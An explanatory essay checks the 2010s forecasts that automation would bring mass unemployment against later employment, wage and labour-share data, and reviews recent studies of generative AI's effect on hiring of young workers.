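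In *Labour's Share*, a speech to trade unionists, Andrew Haldane (2015), then chief economist of the Bank of England, said that up to 15 million UK jobs could be at risk of automation, a figure that British newspapers picked up. The Bank had multiplied Frey and Osborne's probability for each occupation by the number of people working in it and added up the results. About a third of UK jobs had probabilities above 66 percent, a third between 33 and 66 percent, and a third below 33 percent. If these bands average 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, the overall average is one half, and half of the 31 million people then in work is about 15 million.

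Frey and Osborne counted only jobs whose risk of automation was above a cut-off, while Haldane's total also includes a fraction of every fairly safe job. Counting only the jobs above the cut-off would have given a lower total for Britain, about 10 million. Haldane warned that such projections might be "far too pessimistic".

The World Economic Forum's *Five Million Jobs by 2020* (2016) forecast that disruption would eliminate 7.1 million jobs and create 2.1 million in 15 large economies between 2015 and 2020. The Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2016) put the net loss at more than 5.1 million. In 2014 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked technologists and analysts whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of the 1,896 people who replied, 48 percent said yes, according to Pew's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*.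 Pew chose whom to invite and the invited chose whether to answer, so the result doesn't measure expert opinion in general.

| Forecast | Target year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2014: 48% expect more jobs displaced than created | 2025 | US employment up 19.9 million since 2014 |
| World Economic Forum, 2016: net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies | 2020 | US employment up 9.3 million by 2019, then the pandemic |
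| Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2013: technology is already destroying jobs faster than it creates them | None | US employment up 22.6 million by 2025 |
| Haldane, 2015: up to 15 million UK jobs at risk | None | About 3 million more people in work ten years later |
| Ford, 2015: possible mass unemployment | None | Unemployment fell or stayed low in most rich countries |

### The forecasts for 2020 and 2025

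The World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of 5.1 million jobs in 15 economies with 65 percent of the world's workforce, or roughly two billion people. That would have been only about one job in 400. The Forum expected gains in five of the economies, including 1.37 jobs created for each one lost in the United States and 2.91 in the United Kingdom, so employment growth in those two countries is consistent with its forecast. But it expected net losses in France, Germany and Japan, where employment rose between 2015 and 2019. Employment fell in China, but mostly because the working-age population was shrinking.

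The survey method probably contributed to the error. The Forum surveyed personnel and strategy chiefs at more than 350 of the world's largest companies. These executives know which jobs they plan to cut, but little about hiring by companies that don't exist yet, or by the restaurants and clinics where their staff spend their wages.

The Forum's record on particular kinds of work is mixed. It expected two-thirds of the job losses to be in routine office work, and American office employment has been shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that office and administrative occupations will lose another 762,000 jobs between 2024 and 2034, the most of any group. The Forum also expected health care to be the worst-affected industry, but the Bureau projects that health care and social assistance will add 2.0 million of the 5.2 million new US jobs over the same period.

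US employment was 153.5 million in both 2015 and the target year, 2020. Comparing only those two years makes the pessimists seem more accurate, because nearly all the growth in between was lost in a few weeks of the pandemic, when governments closed businesses and customers stayed at home. Employment reached 164.4 million in 2022, above its 2019 level. Some employers did replace workers during the pandemic, and some shops never brought back all their cashiers, but a lasting wave of automation would have kept total employment lower for much longer. Unemployment figures from 2020 are also hard to compare between countries, because European governments paid firms to keep idle staff on the payroll, while many American workers were laid off and claimed benefits.

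The Pew question is harder to judge because it asked about jobs that technology displaces and creates, not about total employment. If the question is read literally, the 48 percent may have been right. By Atkinson and Wu's count, technology directly destroyed more jobs than it created even in 2010–2015, which had the best ratio since the 1950s. The 52 percent who said no mostly expected people to invent new kinds of work, which is a different claim. But many of the pessimists also predicted that large numbers of people would be effectively unemployable and that there would be breakdowns in social order, and neither had happened by 2025.

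Some of the optimists correctly predicted that robots would not cause mass unemployment, but they reasoned from too low an estimate of the technology. David Clark, a senior researcher at MIT, told Pew that autonomous devices would not be truly autonomous in 12 years. Twelve years later, Waymo was giving half a million driverless rides a week, and total employment was still near its record high.

### Employment and unemployment since 2010

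US employment rose from 141.9 million in 2010 to 162.8 million in 2019 and 170.0 million in 2024. Population growth accounts for part of the rise, and Michael Handel complains in an article for BLS that writers on automation usually leave it out. The employment rate, the share of a group that has a job, adjusts for population growth. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, who are mostly too old for college and too young to retire, the rate fell from a record of nearly 82 percent in 2000 to about 75 percent in 2010. It recovered to about 80 percent in 2019 and nearly 81 percent in 2024. Across the OECD, the rate for people aged 15 to 64 rose from about 65 percent in 2010 to about 70 percent in 2024.

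The table shows average unemployment in six large economies, from national labour force surveys, rounded to whole percentages.

| | 2010 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| United Kingdom | 8% | 4% | 5% |
| Germany | 7% | 3% | 4% |
| France | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Italy | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Canada | 8% | 6% | 7% |

Japan, which has more factory robots than any of these countries, had an unemployment rate of about 2.5 percent in 2025. In Britain, Canada and Germany, the rate has risen gradually since 2019 but remains lower than in 2010, when the forecasters were forming their views.

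The forecasters can fairly object that almost any later year looks good beside 2010, the bottom of a deep recession, but that recession also shaped their forecasts. Brynjolfsson's chart ended in 2011, with the lines far apart, when the economy had barely begun to recover. Between 2010 and 2019, employment grew by about 15 percent and output per hour in business by about 10 percent, or 1.1 percent a year. If technology had caused a decoupling, productivity should have grown faster than employment. Brynjolfsson also told the magazine that productivity was "at record levels", which is true in almost any year when it grows. In the same article, the economist David Autor doubted that productivity had been rising robustly, and the later figures support him.

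For a couple of years after 2021, most rich countries had high inflation and unusually many job vacancies, which is partial evidence against Ford's argument that automation would leave firms short of customers. Such a shortage should have kept prices weak and made workers easy to find. It could still happen with far more automation, though governments could counter it by cutting interest rates, spending more or sending people money.

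### What critics argued in the 2010s

Autor accused journalists and expert commentators of overstating how far machines replace people and ignoring how often they make people more productive. In a passage quoted in The Week's *Is the internet killing middle class jobs?*, he attributed the weak job market after 2000 to the end of the dot-com boom and the later collapse of the housing market, both of which cut investment. He also pointed to disruption in the US labour market, mainly from competition with Chinese imports. Those causes fit the timing better than computers do, because firms had been buying computers for decades before employment suddenly sagged.

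Autor begins his article with a warning from the early 1960s that new industries had "comparatively few jobs for the unskilled or semiskilled". The age of this complaint should lower confidence in it today, though it doesn't prove the complaint wrong.

In the Economic Policy Institute's *The zombie robot argument lurches on* (2017), Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens looked for signs of a surge in automation and found a slowdown. The stock of computer hardware in US businesses grew 15.6 percent a year in 1995–2002 and 4.8 percent a year in 2007–2016, while annual growth in software fell from 16.3 to 4.2 percent. American workers had their best across-the-board wage growth in a generation in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when indicators of automation were rising rapidly.

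Mishel and Bivens also improved on Atkinson and Wu's measure of job churn, using the same census data. They calculated each occupation's share of all jobs at the start and end of a decade and then took

**occupational change = ½ × sum over occupations of |share at the end − share at the start|**

The measure takes half the sum of the changes because the sum counts each shift twice, once where an occupation gains share and once where another loses it. If clerks fall from 30 to 25 percent of jobs and nurses rise from 10 to 15 percent, the sizes of the changes add up to 10 points, but only 5 percent of jobs moved from one occupation to another. Unlike Atkinson and Wu's churn, this measure doesn't rise just because total employment grows. Mishel and Bivens also doubled the change for 2010–2015 to put it on a ten-year basis.

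| Period | Share of jobs that moved between occupations, per decade |
|---|---|
| 1940s | 13.4% |
| 1950s | 12.9% |
| 1960s | 11.8% |
| 1970s | 13.2% |
| 1980s | 9.2% |
| 1990s | 9.3% |
| 2000s | 6.3% |
| 2010–2015, doubled | 6.1% |

The decline of farming inflates the early figures for occupational change, because farm occupations fell from 14.3 percent of jobs in 1940 to 2.5 percent in 1960. Excluding farming, occupational change in the 2000s was still 45 percent slower than in 1940–1980.

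This measure helps to show whether machines were pushing large numbers of people into worse jobs instead of out of work, which productivity figures do not show. If machines had taken 47 percent of jobs over 20 years and everyone affected had moved to a different occupation, about 24 percent of jobs would have moved between occupations per decade. That is about four times the measured rate for 2010–2015 and nearly twice the rate of the 1940s. A shift that large would have shown up in the measure, although it misses changes within occupations, such as a warehouse job becoming more closely monitored and less pleasant.

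Atkinson and Wu thought Americans should worry about too little disruption. By their count, occupations lost jobs in the 15 years to 2015 at a little over half the rate of the 1960s, 1970s and 1990s. Mishel and Bivens accepted the finding but drew a different lesson. They blamed poor pay on policy, including weaker unions and governments' failure to keep unemployment low. They thought talk of robots distracted from those causes.

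Aaron Benanav, a historian and sociologist, offered a third reading in *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020). He agreed with the forecasters that there is too little demand for workers, but he thought the cause was slow growth in output. If average hours don't change,

**growth in employment = growth in output − growth in output per hour**

With the same 1.5 percent annual growth in output per hour, employment rises 1.5 percent a year if output grows 3 percent and falls 0.5 percent a year if output grows 1 percent. Benanav argued that too many countries had built up the same manufacturing industries, which held down prices, profits and investment, and that no other sector had grown fast enough to make up for it. He expected underemployment, because people without savings or generous benefits have to take whatever work they can find.

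Haldane's speech contains some evidence of this kind. About 3.5 million people in Britain wanted to work more, by an average of 11 hours a week, equivalent to roughly a million full-time jobs. American manufacturing, where output barely grew for two decades, fits Benanav's account well. His explanation also predicts weak productivity growth, because firms that expect few sales buy little new equipment, whereas the automation story predicts strong productivity growth. The record employment rates of the 2020s fit his explanation less well. Under a lasting shortage of demand for workers, employers should have had trouble filling jobs at all levels of pay only if they were offering too few hours or too little money, but in 2021 and 2022 many were raising both.

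### Pay, middle-skill work and the labour share

The forecasters' claims about the quality of work and who gets the gains had more support than their predictions of mass unemployment. Haldane calculated that the median American worker would have been 40 percent better off in 2015 if real wages had kept pace with productivity since 1970. For the median British worker, the figure was 20 percent, counting from 1990.

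Middle-wage jobs had also been disappearing. Computers took over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory jobs, while employment grew among higher-paid professionals and lower-paid cleaners, care workers and restaurant staff. Economists call this job polarization, or hollowing out. Haldane found earlier examples. Between 1850 and 1910, the middle-skilled share of American manufacturing jobs fell from 40 to 23 percent as factories replaced craftsmen. In his account, labour's share of British income also fell early in the 19th century and took decades to recover.

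Mishel and Bivens dispute how much of this applies to recent years. They cite studies finding that jobs in the 2000s grew mainly in the lowest-paid occupations, not at both ends of the pay scale, and note that most wage inequality is between people in the same occupation. They are probably right that polarization can't explain the recent rise in inequality. But growth mainly in the lowest-paid work is hardly better for people who used to hold middle-paid jobs.

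The fall in the labour share is the forecasters' strongest evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates that workers received 52.7 percent of the value of US business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was usually above 60 percent in the second half of the 20th century. If it were 60 percent now, workers' total pay would be about 14 percent higher for the same output.

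The recent fall follows from figures in the same release:

**growth in the labour share ≈ growth in real hourly pay − growth in output per hour**

Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent and output per hour rose 2.4 percent. Assuming firms' prices rose as fast as consumer prices, labor's share of output fell by about 1.7 percent of its value, from roughly 53.6 percent. Nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent. Kathy Bostjancic, chief economist at the insurer Nationwide, told Marketplace that pay is growing but inflation is eating into it, and that productivity gains should allow higher wages in the long run.

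Machines that replace workers would lower the labour share, as Ford and Brynjolfsson feared, but so would weaker unions, or firms with enough market power to raise prices or hold down wages. Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, blame the fall on the balance of power between employers and workers and think AI has little to do with it. The fall may also overstate the gain to owners, because capital's share includes the money firms spend replacing software and servers, which quickly wear out or become obsolete.

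The argument about causes matters more for choosing a remedy than it does for workers. The forecasters predicted that output would grow, owners would receive a larger share of it, and there would be too few jobs. By 2026, output and the owners' share had both grown in the United States, but the predicted job shortage had not occurred.

### AI and jobs since 2022

Generative AI has reopened the question. The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, one of the original forecasters, with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company, they sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do and followed employment by age.

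From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 6 percent, while employment of older people in the same occupations rose. Among software developers aged 22 to 25, it fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak. Because these declines could reflect trouble at particular firms, such as technology companies that had hired too many people, the three economists compared exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group still fell by 13 percent relative to those in the least exposed. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, not in those where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. Pay hardly changed.

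A 13 percent loss among the youngest workers need not involve layoffs. About a quarter of people aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, so about two-thirds of the group turned over between late 2022 and July 2025. If everyone joins at 22, cutting entry-level hiring by a fifth would be enough to shrink the group by 13 percent. The effect on total employment would be small. Roughly 12 million Americans of that age have jobs, and if a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 13 percent loss is about 300,000 jobs, or 0.2 percent of total employment.

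Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*. They identified firms that had advertised for people to build AI into the business. Junior employment at these firms fell compared with other firms, mostly because those firms hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment did not fall.

The main objection to these results is timing. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which hit technology companies hard, and software job postings were falling before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A change in US tax law in 2022 also made it more expensive to employ software developers. Comparing jobs within firms removes only some of these effects, because a company under pressure may cut its junior developers first for reasons unrelated to AI.

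Other researchers have found little or no effect. Martha Gimbel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, used the same kind of occupational measure as Mishel and Bivens. They found that the mix of US occupations had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when the internet arrived, but that the faster change had begun before the release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out average effects larger than 1 percent on pay or hours.

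These findings conflict less than they appear to. A loss of 0.2 percent of all jobs is too small to show in Gimbel's measure, and the Danish study mostly follows people who already had work, so it could miss graduates who weren't hired. AI may well have reduced entry-level hiring in a few occupations while leaving nearly all other jobs unaffected. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory similarly found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

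The state of the US labour market makes that hard to confirm. Marketplace called it "low-hire, low-fire" in late 2026, and when employers stop hiring for any reason, people looking for a first job suffer most. Most of the published studies also rely on data from 2025 or earlier, when firms had little experience with AI agents that can complete long tasks.

Official projections can't show whether AI will cause mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects US employment to grow only 3.1 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 13.0 percent in the previous decade, but it attributes the slowdown mainly to an ageing population. Its method assumes gradual technological change and full employment in the final year, so it would not project mass unemployment even if AI were about to cause it.
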